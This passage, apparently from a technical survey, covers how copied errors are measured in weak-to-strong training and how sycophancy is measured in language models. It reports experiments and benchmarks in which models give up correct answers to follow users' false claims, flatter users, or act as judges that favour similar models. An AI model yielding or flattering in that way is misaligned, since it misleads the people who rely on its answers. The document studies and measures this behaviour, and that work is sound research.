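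In the running example, the supervisor is right on 70% of items and the student on 78.5%. The expected overlap is 0.785 × 0.7 + 0.215 × 0.3, or 0.614. On yes/no items, the observed overlap equals their agreement, 0.845. So error consistency is (0.845 − 0.614) / (1 − 0.614), or about 0.60.

The earlier calculation assumed random guessing, which left only 30 of the 180 repeats unexplained. Error consistency instead assumes that the student's 215 errors are spread evenly over all 1,000 items. About 65 of them should then fall on the supervisor's 300 mistakes, leaving 115 repeats unexplained. Random guessing is a reasonable assumption if the student knows nothing about the items the supervisor got wrong, and an even spread is reasonable if all items are equally hard, but real items are usually somewhere in between. The ceiling student's 75 repeats are the best baseline for measuring copying because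 they come from a trained model and depend on neither assumption.

High error consistency therefore does not prove copying. The next table adds the ceiling student to the two equally accurate students from the discussion of PGR, which repeated 180 and 90 of the supervisor's mistakes.

| | Student A | Student B | Ceiling student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 78.5% | 78.5% | 90% |
| Repeat rate | 60% | 30% | 25% |
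| Agreement with the supervisor | 84.5% | 66.5% | 75% |
| Expected by chance | 61.4% | 61.4% | 66% |
| Error consistency | 0.60 | 0.13 | 0.26 |

Error consistency clearly separates Students A and B, which had identical PGRs. But the ceiling student, which never saw the supervisor's labels, scores 0.26, twice as much as Student B, which learned only from those labels. Student B repeats 90 of the supervisor's mistakes, but it makes so many other errors that this is not far above the 65 repeats expected by chance. The ceiling student makes few errors, and three quarters of them are on questions the supervisor also got wrong.

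In a simple model from *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025), κ equals the rate of copying. One classifier copies another on a fraction p of items and otherwise answers independently with the same accuracy. The two then overlap on all the copied items and on a chance share of the rest, so the formula gives κ = p. On real items, though, shared difficulty produces the same pattern as copying, so κ alone doesn't give the rate of copying.

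Differences in accuracy also limit how high error consistency can go. If a student is right on 90% of items and its supervisor on 70%, the student makes too few errors to match all of the supervisor's. Even if every one of the ceiling student's errors fell on a supervisor's mistake, its error consistency would be only 0.41, compared with a maximum of 0.78 for Student A. As shares of these maximums, Student A's 0.60 and the ceiling student's 0.26 are much closer, at 77% and 64%.

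A perfect student has an error consistency of 0 with any imperfect supervisor, and the measure is undefined when both are perfect. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* warns that this dependence on accuracy can distort comparisons between groups. For instance, people tend to have similar accuracies, so pairs of people can be expected to score higher than person-machine pairs, whatever the reasons for their mistakes.

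### Different wrong answers, and uncertain ones

When there are more than two options, error consistency can also overstate agreement, because it measures only whether each answer is right. Two models that are always wrong get a perfect score of 1 even if they never choose the same wrong answer. The metric doesn't account for confidence either. If one model puts 51% on yes and another puts 49%, their predictions are nearly identical, but their answers count as opposite.

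Goel and colleagues designed *CAPA* (Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement) to deal with both problems. It keeps the error consistency formula and changes the two quantities that go into it.

For the observed agreement, CAPA multiplies the probabilities that the two models give to each option, adds up the products, and averages over all questions. This is the chance that the models would give the same answer if each picked one at random from its own probabilities. Two different wrong answers now count as a disagreement.

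For the agreement expected by chance, let p̄<sub>1</sub> and p̄<sub>2</sub> be the average probabilities that the two models give to the correct option. If every question has n options,

$$c_{\text{exp}} = \bar p_1\,\bar p_2 + \frac{(1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)}{n-1}.$$

The formula divides by n − 1 because two unrelated models that are both wrong will often choose different wrong options. With four options and the accuracies from the running example, the expected agreement falls from 0.614 to 0.571. For yes/no questions answered without probabilities, CAPA is the same as error consistency, so the result is still 0.60.

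Because CAPA uses probabilities, it is 0 for two identical models that always split their probability evenly between yes and no. Answers drawn from them at random would match only half the time. CAPA is better suited to models that usually favor one answer.

CAPA still requires ground truth. The observed agreement can be computed from the models' outputs alone, but the chance term requires the probability each model gives to the correct answer. Since the chance term uses only the averages of these probabilities, trusted labels for a representative sample of questions would be enough to estimate it.

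### Similar judges and similar supervisors

Goel and colleagues used this measure to test whether models acting as judges favor models that resemble them. They gave 39 models 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test, in both multiple-choice and free-form versions. They used the multiple-choice answers to calculate each model's accuracy and its similarity to each judge. Nine judges then marked the free-form answers right or wrong without an answer key.

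Every judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself, with an average correlation of 0.84. Much of that could reflect quality, because good models resemble good judges. After the experimenters controlled for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65 and still statistically significant for all nine judges. In one case, a large Qwen model marked a small Qwen model right on 71% of questions and a large Llama model right on 67%, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version, 51% to 41%.

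A judge without an answer key relies on its own knowledge, so even without any copying, it is likely to accept a wrong answer that it would have given itself. The study shows only a correlation, and Goel and colleagues point out that proving the cause would require making a model less similar to the judge without making it less capable.

In the weak-to-strong experiment, the researchers measured how similar each student was to its supervisor before training. Students improved more on tasks where the two were less alike, and the correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85. It weakened to −0.35 once the researchers controlled for the difference in accuracy between student and supervisor, so that difference may explain most of the raw relationship. The remaining relationship makes sense because a supervisor that knows different things from the student can teach it something, and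 a student whose errors are unrelated to the supervisor's is more likely to already know the right answer where a label is wrong.

### Are models' mistakes becoming more alike?

If models are growing more similar, shared mistakes will become more common whether or not anyone trains one model on another's labels. Goel and colleagues looked for such a trend in 130 language models from a public leaderboard. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each one with models in its group from other developers, so that models derived from one another would not distort the result. More capable models had higher CAPA, and the trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions. Harder questions produced only slightly more similarity, so the researchers don't think difficulty explains the trend.

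Kim and colleagues found the same trend using a different measure, how often two models choose the same wrong answer on questions they both get wrong. Across 349 models, the average was 42%, compared with about 13% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. Every pair agreed more often than expected by chance.

They then used a regression to see which pairs matched most. Pairs matched more often when the models shared a developer or underlying design, and when the models were more accurate. On Helm, a separate leaderboard with 71 models, the regression implies that two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average would match on about 13 percentage points more of their shared errors than two average models. The figure was 5 points on the larger leaderboard. More accurate models also made more similar errors when 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions,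 though "errors" there meant differences from a human's subjective rating.

The two studies are not fully independent because both use the same public leaderboard, but Helm and the résumé ratings give the result some separate support. Both studies date from 2025, so they can't show whether the trend has continued in the much stronger models released since.

Faulty answer keys might also account for some of the shared mistakes. When the key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer appear to share a mistake. As models improve, they make fewer real errors, so these false ones become a larger share of the errors counted. Hand-checking a sample of the questions that the best models all "miss" would show how much this matters.

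High error agreement doesn't even distinguish models known to be related from models with no known connection. Kim and colleagues report that two Llama models, one built on the other, gave the same wrong answer on 97% of the questions both missed. The pair mentioned earlier, from different companies with no publicly known connection, matched even more often. That pair may have an undisclosed link, but we can't tell from the answers alone.

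If the trend has continued, a raw repeat rate will increasingly overstate copying, because a ceiling student will also share more of the supervisor's mistakes. A supervisor swap will also become harder, since it requires two supervisors that make different mistakes.

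## Why does a student copy some errors and correct others?

A student trained on a supervisor's labels makes some mistakes it would not otherwise have made, but it rarely copies all of the supervisor's mistakes. Experiments and theory both suggest that it mostly copies those it can predict.

### Predictable and random mistakes

Burns and colleagues tested this with artificial supervisors that were equally accurate but made different kinds of mistakes. They trained linear classifiers on the numbers that a mid-sized language model computes internally for each of a set of science questions. Each supervisor used only the first part of this list of numbers. The student used a longer part, so it could in principle reproduce its supervisor exactly. It came close, agreeing with the supervisor far more often than the supervisor was right, and it was hardly more accurate than the supervisor.

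The experimenters then started from the correct answers and flipped labels at random until the labels were as inaccurate as before. These errors were unrelated to the questions, so the student had no pattern to learn from them and became much more accurate than its labels. In a third version, the experimenters added random flips to one predictable supervisor's labels. The student became about as accurate as that supervisor had been before the flips, which suggests that it averaged out the random errors and copied the predictable ones.

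The kind of error mattered on the language tasks too. When the errors were random, students often kept improving throughout training, without the later overfitting that a real weak model's labels had caused. Students overfit much sooner when the experimenters mislabeled the longest prompts, probably because "give the opposite answer if the prompt is long" is a simple rule.

In the most extreme test, each prompt gave the supervisor's answer in a sentence such as "I think this is incorrect" and asked what the model thought. The student only had to learn to repeat that opinion, and the average PGR was 0.002, compared with about 0.2 on the original tasks. With the confidence loss, PGR was only 0.046, although it had previously reached about 0.8.

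Human supervisors make both systematic and random errors. The examiner who books new machines as everyday expenses makes the same error every time, and she may also mark a few papers wrongly because she is tired. If the trainee does more papers, her random errors will tend to cancel out, but he will learn her wrong rule more thoroughly. A capable model may easily learn many such rules. Good results with random errors are therefore weak evidence that a student will overcome a person's misconceptions.

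### Copying as a projection

*Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, 2024) gives a geometric account of which errors a student copies. The account applies to tasks where the answer is a number, such as a molecule's solubility, and measures error as the average squared difference between two sets of answers.

Every possible set of answers can be treated as a point in space, with the squared distance between two points equal to the average squared difference between their answers. The student can reach only some of these points, which can be pictured as a flat floor. The supervisor's labels are a point above the floor. Training moves the student to the point on the floor nearest to the labels, which is directly below them. This is called *projecting* the labels onto the floor.

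Suppose the truth is also on the floor, and the supervisor's labels are 3 units away from it horizontally and 4 units above it. The supervisor's error is 3² + 4², or 25. The student ends up directly below the labels, so its *misfit*, the squared distance between its outputs and the labels, is 4², or 16. It has copied all of the horizontal error and none of the vertical error, so it is still 3 units from the truth and its error is 3², or 9.

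The floor doesn't have to be flat. It is enough that the student's options are *convex*, meaning that the student can also produce any blend of two sets of answers it can produce. Call the supervisor's labels W, the trained student's answers S and the truth T. For any t between 0 and 1, the student could have produced the blend S + t(T − S). Training chose S instead, so the blend can't be closer to W:

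$$\|S-W\|^2 \le \|S-W+t(T-S)\|^2.$$

Expanding the right-hand side, cancelling and dividing by t gives

$$0 \le 2\langle S-W,\,T-S\rangle + t\,\|T-S\|^2.$$

The angle brackets denote the inner product, which is negative when two directions point mostly against each other. As t shrinks towards zero, the last term vanishes, so the inner product can't be negative. It also appears when we split the supervisor's error into two steps, from W to S and from S to T:

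$$\|T-W\|^2 = \|T-S\|^2 + \|S-W\|^2 + 2\langle S-W,\,T-S\rangle.$$

Dropping a term that is zero or positive leaves

$$\text{student error} \le \text{supervisor error} - \text{misfit}.$$

On a flat floor, the inner product is zero and this is Pythagoras' theorem. Under these assumptions, the student improves on its supervisor by at least the amount the two disagree. We can measure this disagreement, or misfit, without knowing any correct answers.

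Charikar and colleagues tested the result by predicting properties of molecules. They trained only the last layer of a pretrained network, which keeps the set of functions the student can learn convex, and the student's improvement over its supervisor closely followed the misfit. They also used the formula to choose among students with different supervisors, picking the one with the lowest supervisor error minus misfit. This requires some trusted labels to measure the supervisor's error. The method identified the best student on two of three datasets. On the third, the selected student had an error of 5.00, while the best had 3.84.

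In one case the formula gave an upper bound of −0.89 on the student's squared error, which can't be negative. The actual error was 1.39. Charikar and colleagues attribute such results to differences between theory and practice, since a real student may be unable to represent the truth exactly and sees only a limited number of labels.

### When the student can't represent the truth

The first of these problems can reverse the conclusion. Keep the supervisor's labels 4 units above the floor and 3 units from the truth horizontally, but let the truth rise off the floor:

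| Height of the truth | Supervisor error | Misfit | Student error | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 16 | 9 | 16 |
| 1 | 18 | 16 | 10 | 8 |
| 2 | 13 | 16 | 13 | 0 |
| 4 | 9 | 16 | 25 | −16 |

The misfit is 16 in every row, so we can't tell from misfit alone which row describes a given student. In the first row, it measures how much the student gained by discarding the supervisor's error. In the last, the supervisor had the height right, and the misfit measures how much the student lost by being unable to match it.

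Charikar and colleagues produced this reversal by swapping the strong and weak models, which turned their graphs of improvement against misfit into mirror images of the originals. The reversal also occurred without a swap, because a larger student is not always the stronger one. When they pretrained an eight-layer and a two-layer network on very little data, the larger network learned the worse representation, and its misfit again measured a loss rather than an improvement.

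*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) points out that analyses of this kind often assume the student can represent the truth, without explaining why a larger student is usually needed. If a student can already represent the truth, making it larger can only let it represent more of the supervisor's errors. In this account, a larger student helps only if pretraining has brought what it can represent closer to the truth.

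Two supervisors with the same average error can produce students with very different errors. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) gives an example of two cases in which the supervisor's average squared error is 5, but the student's is 3 in one case and 6 in the other. The cases differ only in whether the student can represent the largest part of the supervisor's error.

*Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025) extends the misfit result to classification. The guaranteed improvement is in cross-entropy, which depends on the probabilities the student assigns to answers, so the student may not get more answers right.

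### Correct labels on similar examples

*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) deals directly with right and wrong answers, in a setting where the supervisor may leave some examples unlabeled. It distinguishes *pseudolabel correction*, in which the student is more accurate than the supervisor's labels on the labeled examples, from *coverage expansion*, in which the student does well on the unlabeled ones.

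Whether a student copies or corrects an error depends on how the supervisor labeled similar examples, or *neighbors*. Suppose a supervisor labels film reviews and mistakenly calls one positive because of the word "incredible" in "an incredible waste of time". Nine paraphrases of this review don't use that word, and the supervisor correctly labels them negative. A student that gives similar reviews the same answer will contradict only one label if it calls all ten negative, but nine if it calls them all positive, so it fits the labels best by correcting the mistake. The same tendency extends correct answers to neighbors that have no label. But if the supervisor had mislabeled all ten reviews, the student would fit the labels best by copying the mistakes.

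The student must also represent the ten reviews as similar. Lang and colleagues describe a student that only counts words. This student can put all its weight on "incredible" and "horrible" and reproduce a supervisor that uses the same two words, including its mistakes. A student that starts from a pretrained representation of whole sentences can't separate those words from their context so easily.

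They tested the second kind of student on real film reviews. The supervisor labeled a review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible", negative if the reverse was true, and otherwise gave no label. The supervisor mislabeled 11% of the negative reviews it covered, and the student mislabeled 4%. But on positive reviews, the supervisor was wrong on 33% and the student on 35%. On reviews the supervisor had skipped, the student was wrong on 16% of the negative ones and 29% of the positive ones, compared with the 50% error rate expected from guessing. These are the worst results from five training runs.

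The theory helps to explain the difference. For a student that always gives neighbors the same answer, and under some further conditions, Lang and colleagues prove that

$$\text{student error} \le d + \alpha\left(1 - \tfrac{3}{2}c\right).$$

Here d is the student's disagreement with the labels and α is the supervisor's error rate. The *expansion*, c, measures how widely the correctly labeled examples connect to the mislabeled ones. If c is 0.5, any group containing a sufficiently large fraction p of the correctly labeled examples has neighbors that make up at least a fraction p/2 of the mislabeled ones. The estimated c was 0.85 for negative reviews and 0.50 for positive ones. For positive reviews, the formula gives an upper limit of 37% on the student's error rate, which is above the supervisor's error rate and so does not guarantee any correction. For negative reviews, a tighter version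 of the formula gives a limit of 5%.

Disagreement with the supervisor weakens the guarantee in this formula but strengthens it in the misfit result. The misfit result assumes that the truth is within the student's reach and that the student has found the best fit, so any remaining disagreement is the supervisor's error. Without those assumptions, a disagreement may be a new mistake by the student.

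### What stops the student from copying everything?

Both accounts rely on something that prevents the student from matching its labels perfectly. Researchers disagree about what this is, and have proposed the student's size, regularization, early stopping and a shortage of labels.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) shows that a student can beat its supervisor simply by being larger, without any pretraining, in networks whose first layer is random and stays fixed. The improvement has a limit, and *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) identifies conditions under which students reach it. The student's error then scales as the square of the supervisor's, so cutting the supervisor's error to a tenth cuts the student's to about a hundredth.

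Size alone isn't enough, however. According to *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025), Medvedev and colleagues show that a student much wider than its supervisor must also stop training early. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) proves for one type of network that, with plentiful data, there is a moment in training when the student gives the right answer on every training example, including the mislabeled ones.

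Moniri and Hassani study *regularization*, which discourages a model from fitting its training data too closely. They use ridge regression, a linear method that penalizes large weights. If the supervisor's penalty was too small, the supervisor has fitted some of the noise in its own training data, and a student with a suitable penalty can remove part of that noise. If the supervisor's penalty was already at or above the best value, a student trained by the same method cannot beat the supervisor. But a student whose penalty suits the task better, for instance by penalizing some weights more than others, can beat even a well-tuned supervisor.

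*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) removes all these advantages. The student and supervisor are the same kind of linear model, and both train to completion without a penalty. The student can still outperform the supervisor if it has fewer labels than adjustable weights. It can then recover only part of the supervisor's solution, and it tends to keep the directions in which the data vary most. If the supervisor is more reliable in those directions, the student loses more error than useful signal.

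A student can do better than its supervisor when it has enough labels to learn most of the signal but too few to reproduce all the errors. In one simulation with 400 weights, the student did worse than its supervisor with fewer than about 17 labels and better with more, but its advantage shrank towards zero as the number of labels approached 400. With 400 or more labels, the student copies its supervisor exactly.

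Zeinalpour and Najafi gave the student a larger random-feature network than the supervisor's, and found that whichever was scarcer, labels or the student's features, determined how much error the student inherited. When labels were scarcer, the number of labels had to fall within a limited range to help, whereas more labels only helped when features were scarcer.

These mechanisms are compatible, because each keeps the student from learning part of the supervisor's solution. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) describes their shared result for linear regression, where the student inherits all of the supervisor's error in the directions it learns and suppresses the error in the others.

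### When should copying increase?

A Bayesian argument suggests that none of these limits will hold forever. *Weak-To-Strong Generalization*, a 2025 LessWrong post with the same title as the paper by Burns and colleagues, compares the student to someone learning from a textbook full of typos. A reader who considers only grammatical sentences can't learn the typos, so he learns a mostly corrected version of the book. But a strong enough student could also consider the hypothesis "the labels are whatever this supervisor would say". With enough labels, the student will come to favor that hypothesis because it predicts the labels better than the truth does.

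A hypothesis that models the supervisor can quickly become more probable than one that treats the supervisor's errors as random. Suppose the supervisor is right on 70% of items. If its errors are random, each correct label has a probability of 0.7 and each wrong one 0.3. Under the hypothesis that models the supervisor, every label has a probability of 0.95. Each correct label then multiplies the odds in favor of this hypothesis by about 1.36, and each wrong one by about 3.17. Even if the odds against it start at a trillion to one, they are about even after 50 labels, and after 100 they are more than a trillion to one in its favor.

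The argument requires a student that can model its supervisor this well, and a larger student won't necessarily be able to. The post compares this to old video games, which need far more powerful hardware to emulate than they needed to run. The argument also describes the limit as students get stronger, so it doesn't predict how strong a student must be before it copies its supervisor's errors instead of correcting them.

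The accounts lead to different predictions:

| What limits copying | Copying should increase with | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| The student can't predict the errors | A better model of the supervisor | Language models with artificial errors |
| Similar examples have correct labels | Mistakes that cluster together | One test on film reviews |
| Regularization | A weaker penalty on the student | Proofs and simulations |
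| Early stopping | Longer training | Language models and proofs |
| Too few labels to copy everything | More labels | Simulations and language models |

The best test of the last prediction is *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025), which trained language models of up to 12.6 billion parameters on other models' predictions. Some students beat their supervisors when data were limited, but they lost this advantage as the data grew. This matches the distillation experiments by Stanton and colleagues, in which agreement rose and accuracy fell as they added images. But the students in *Distillation Scaling Laws* learned language from their supervisors from scratch. A student that already knows much of the task from pretraining may keep its advantage for longer.

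The effect of the student's size is harder to predict. A larger student is better able to model its supervisor, which should increase copying, but it is also more likely to know the right answer. Larger students repeated fewer mistakes in the main experiments by Burns and colleagues, but almost all the improvement vanished when the supervisor's answer was in the prompt and copying was easy. These experiments used only models or simple rules as supervisors, so they can't show which effect would be stronger with a human supervisor whose way of thinking the student knows well.

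## How is agreement with a user's false belief measured?

Deference to an opinion in the prompt is easier to isolate than copying learned in training, because researchers can remove the opinion and repeat the question without training another model. In this section, the supervisor is always a user, usually a simulated one.

### The basic test

The simplest test has four steps:

1. Ask the model a question without any hint of what the user thinks.
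2. Add a claim or an objection from the user, such as "I think the answer is B".
3. Record the model's new answer.
4. Compare both answers with the user's claim and with the correct answer.

The neutral answer in step 1 matters because the later answer rarely looks suspicious by itself. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) compared models' responses to neutral and biased prompts and found almost no difference in length, sentence structure or sentiment.

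A user can state a false belief before or after the model answers, and researchers don't always count the same thing in the two cases. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026), a study of medical questions with 1.2 million trials, put a false claim in the user's first message in some trials and counted wrong answers that matched it. In other trials, the claim came after the model had answered, and the study kept only the conversations that began with a right answer and counted reversals. Only the first count can include mistakes the model would have made anyway.

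### Counting the changes

Suppose a user, like the examiner in the earlier example, believes that the cost of installing a new machine is an everyday expense. In 20 separate conversations, we ask a model how to book this cost and offer three options: an expense, part of the machine's value (the correct answer), or part of the building's value. The model's first answer is correct in 16 conversations and "expense" in the other four.

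The user then says, "I think it's an expense." Of the 16 right answers, ten stay the same, five change to "expense" and one changes to "building". The four wrong answers don't change.

Call the first answer v₁, the answer after the claim v₂, the user's claimed answer u and the correct answer y. Let n(…) be the number of conversations that fit a description, and N the total. Four common measures are then

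$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{follow rate} &= \frac{n(v_2=u)}{N} = \frac{9}{20} = 45\%\\[4pt]
\text{regressive flip rate} &= \frac{n(v_1=y,\ v_2\neq y)}{n(v_1=y)} = \frac{6}{16} = 37.5\%\\[4pt]
\text{progressive flip rate} &= \frac{n(v_1\neq y,\ v_2=y)}{n(v_1\neq y)} = \frac{0}{4} = 0\%\\[4pt]
\text{sycophantic capitulation rate} &= \frac{n(v_1=y,\ v_2\neq y)}{N} = \frac{6}{20} = 30\%
\end{aligned}
$$

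A *regressive flip* is a change from a right answer to a wrong one, and a *progressive flip* is the reverse. If all the user's claims are false, the follow rate is the same as the repeat rate from the earlier sections, with the user as supervisor. In this example, the follow rate includes the four conversations in which the model chose "expense" before the user said anything. The claim itself raised the share of "expense" answers by 25 points, from 20% to 45%.

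The last measure, from Jittham's *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), equals the regressive flip rate multiplied by the model's initial accuracy. A more accurate model can therefore score worse simply because it has more right answers to lose. In Jittham's experiment, OpenAI's o3 scored 18% and GPT-4.1 scored 13%, but o3 was right on 73.5% of the items when nobody objected, and GPT-4.1 on only 56%. Dividing by these accuracies shows that the two models gave up nearly the same share of their right answers, about 24% and 23%.

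One conversation per question is often too few. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026) sampled 20 answers for each item and condition. They point out that a model that gives way in 20% of its answers is still most likely to hold firm, so a test that records only its most likely answer would show a rate of 0%.

### Why a single rate misleads

In a hypothetical comparison, model A agrees with 40% of users' false claims and 45% of their true ones, while model B agrees with 10% of the false claims and 80% of the true ones. If half the claims in a test are true, A agrees with 42.5% of all claims and B with 45%. Judged only by this overall rate, B looks slightly more sycophantic, although it is far better at telling which users are right.

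Testing only false claims would rank B above A, but it would also give full credit to a model C that follows 10% of all claims, true or false. C fails to follow most true claims, including those that could correct its mistakes.

*Signal detection theory* separates the two things that a follow rate mixes together. It describes an observer who reports a signal whenever the evidence exceeds some threshold. Here, the model "reports a signal" by following the user. Following a true claim is a hit, and following a false one is a false alarm. With H as the hit rate and FA as the false-alarm rate, *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies the theory to language models' decisions about when to act, gives the standard formulas:

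$$d' = z(H) - z(FA), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(z(H) + z(FA)\bigr).$$

The function z converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A rate of 50% becomes 0, and a rate of 84% becomes about 1. The *sensitivity*, d′ ("d-prime"), measures how well the model distinguishes true claims from false ones. The *criterion*, c, measures the model's bias against following claims, whether true or false.

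| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows false claims | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| Follows true claims | 45% | 80% | 10% |
| Follows overall, if half are true | 42.5% | 45% | 10% |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 0.13 | 2.12 | 0 |
| Criterion, c | 0.19 | 0.22 | 1.28 |

A and B are about equally ready to follow a user, so their criteria are close, but their sensitivities differ greatly. C is no better than A at telling true claims from false ones, and it makes fewer regressive flips only because it rarely changes its answer.

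This analysis is useful only if readiness and sensitivity can change separately. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested this on models' judgments of texts. Manipulations meant to shift the models' bias reliably moved the criterion in all 14 usable comparisons but reliably moved d′ in only three. Even changing the order of the answer options moved the criterion a lot, so the paper treats the criterion as a property of the model and prompt together.

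Real models can differ as much as the invented ones. *Wavering Oracles* (2026) gave models both wrong and correct suggestions. Qwen3-4B accepted 24.9% of the wrong ones and 70.5% of the correct ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.2. Gemma3-4B accepted 49.9% of the wrong ones and 35.8% of the correct ones, so its d′ is negative. SmolLM3-3B accepted every suggestion, so it would get a perfect score on a test of willingness to accept corrections. Sinha (2026) likewise found in *SycoBench-600* that a model's willingness to update doesn't by itself make it selective.

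Models like C are also a practical concern. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found that models that adopt users' positions less often also tend to adopt fewer positions from sources described as reliable. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) reports that methods for reducing unsupported yielding often also reduce justified updating. A lower follow rate after such a fix could therefore mean a higher criterion with no gain in sensitivity.

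A model can get a high d′ without judging whether the claims are true. Researchers often pair false claims with questions the model got right and true claims with questions it got wrong, as Gupta and colleagues did. The model is probably less sure of its wrong answers, so if it gives way whenever it is unsure, it will follow more true claims than false ones.

### What the main benchmarks measure

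Four well-known benchmarks all report "sycophancy", but only some of them have anything to do with truth.

The oldest test, by Ethan Perez and colleagues, measures opinion mirroring. As Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, a user gives some personal background and beliefs, then asks which of two positions the model supports on a topic in politics, philosophy or research on language processing. The score is the share of answers that match the user's views. The questions have no correct answer, so the test can't show whether the model has moved away from the truth.

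*SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) uses correct answers to measure sycophancy in ChatGPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on mathematics problems and medical questions. A simulated user objects to the model's answer at four levels of strength. The weakest is a bare objection, and the stronger levels add, in turn, a claim of expertise, a justification and a made-up citation. The paper counts any change between right and wrong as sycophancy, and this happened in 58.19% of cases. About three quarters of the reported sycophancy was "progressive", meaning that a wrong answer became right (43.52% of cases), and the rest was "regressive", meaning that a right answer became wrong (14.66%).

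SYCON-Bench measures how long a model holds its position during five rounds of disagreement. It reports the round in which the model first changes sides and how many times it changes. In one part of the benchmark, the user's question rests on a false assumption, so there is a fact to defend, but the debates have no definitive correct answer, as *No Matter Who You Are* (2026) notes. *SPINE* (2026) applies pressure for up to 25 turns and adapts each challenge to the model's last reply.

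ELEPHANT measures social sycophancy, the excessive protection of the user's self-image. Its prompts are requests for advice, accounts of personal conflicts and statements that rest on doubtful assumptions. Other models grade whether each reply validates the user's feelings, avoids direct guidance or accepts the user's framing. A separate test gives the model the same conflict from each side and counts it as sycophantic if it excuses both people. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) reports that the 11 models in the original study protected users' self-image 45 percentage points more often than humans did, and sided with whichever party was speaking in 48% of cases.

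| Benchmark | What it counts | Does it need a correct answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Perez and colleagues | Answers that match the user's opinions | No |
| SycEval | Changes between right and wrong after an objection | Yes |
| SYCON-Bench | Rounds until the model changes sides, and number of changes | Only where the question contains a false assumption |
| ELEPHANT | Validation, indirectness, accepted framing, siding with both parties | No, though some items use an online community's verdict |

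A model can do better on one of these tests and worse on another, so the result of one can be misleading about the other. Yang and colleagues scored successive versions of three open models. From the first version to the last, the regressive flip rate fell for all three, while opinion mirroring and social sycophancy rose. For SmolLM3, regressive flips fell from 65.9% to 42.6% and mirroring rose from 71.4% to 91.7%.

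Other comparisons also find little agreement between tests. *PARROT* (2025) notes that the tests in Syco-bench correlate with one another at less than 0.3. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) cites a study in which SYCON-Bench and a test meant to resemble real use ranked models in roughly opposite orders (a correlation of −0.56), but with so few models, this could be chance (p = 0.09).

Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, examined what some of these scores reward. They wrote 55 scenarios in which the user brings valid new evidence, so the model should revise its view if it started out wrong. SYCON-Bench's method recorded a change of sides in 25 of them. In 14 of those 25, Pulipaka and colleagues' own judge found nothing wrong with the conversation. They concede that SYCON-Bench was not built for such scenarios.

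Pulipaka and colleagues also wrote 50 pairs of equally warm replies to ELEPHANT prompts, in which one reply reached a justified conclusion and the other simply endorsed the user. ELEPHANT's validation grader flagged 100% of the justified replies and 96% of the flattering ones. Its framing grader did better, flagging 10% of the justified replies and 88% of the flattering ones, but in a second experiment it flagged 70% to 96% of correct replies in five different styles. These graders detect warmth and agreeableness, which can accompany a correct answer as easily as a wrong one. The researchers were promoting a rival benchmark, but the pairs are a fair test because the two replies differ only in their conclusions.

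### An audit of SycEval

Even when a question has a correct answer, small details of the prompt can change the result. Fanous and colleagues found more sycophancy on mathematics when the objection came before the model's answer (61.75%) than when it came after (56.52%), and they attributed the gap to timing. They found no significant difference on medical questions.

Gupta and colleagues noticed that the two kinds of objection also differed at the two weakest levels, where only an objection that comes before the model's answer includes an alternative answer. It must include one, since there is no answer yet to object to. At the weakest level, the objection that follows the model's answer is only "I think you are wrong are you sure?", and the next level adds only a claim of expertise. At the two strongest levels, both kinds of objection include an answer.

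To separate timing from naming, the researchers added the missing condition, an objection that follows the model's answer and names an alternative. They tested it on three open models, using multiple-choice questions and also SycEval's own free-form questions. The effects below are changes in the follow rate, in percentage points:

| Model and format | Naming an answer | Objecting before instead of after, with an answer named both times |
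|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, multiple choice | +45.7 | −14.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, multiple choice | +48.9 | −33.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, multiple choice | +14.1 | +20.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, free-form | +26.8 | −14.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, free-form | +15.1 | +5.7 (not significant) |

Naming an answer raised the follow rate in every condition, by 14.1 to 49.5 points. The largest increase was for Llama's free-form answers to the weakest objection. At the two strongest objection levels, where SycEval already names an answer both times, the effect fell to a few points and was no longer significant, as we would expect if naming was responsible. Once both objections named an answer, the timing effect reversed in three of the five conditions, so that models followed the user less when the objection came first.

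Part of the naming effect may come from the way the researchers counted. When the user names no answer, the follow rate still counts matches with a particular answer that the researchers had in mind. A model that gives way and picks a different wrong answer doesn't count as following. The separate flip rates avoid this problem, because any change from right to wrong counts. For Llama on multiple-choice questions, they were:

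| | Right answers lost | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Objection after, no answer named | 29.3% | 44.2% |
| Objection after, answer named | 59.2% | 96.0% |
| Objection before, answer named | 22.7% | 73.7% |

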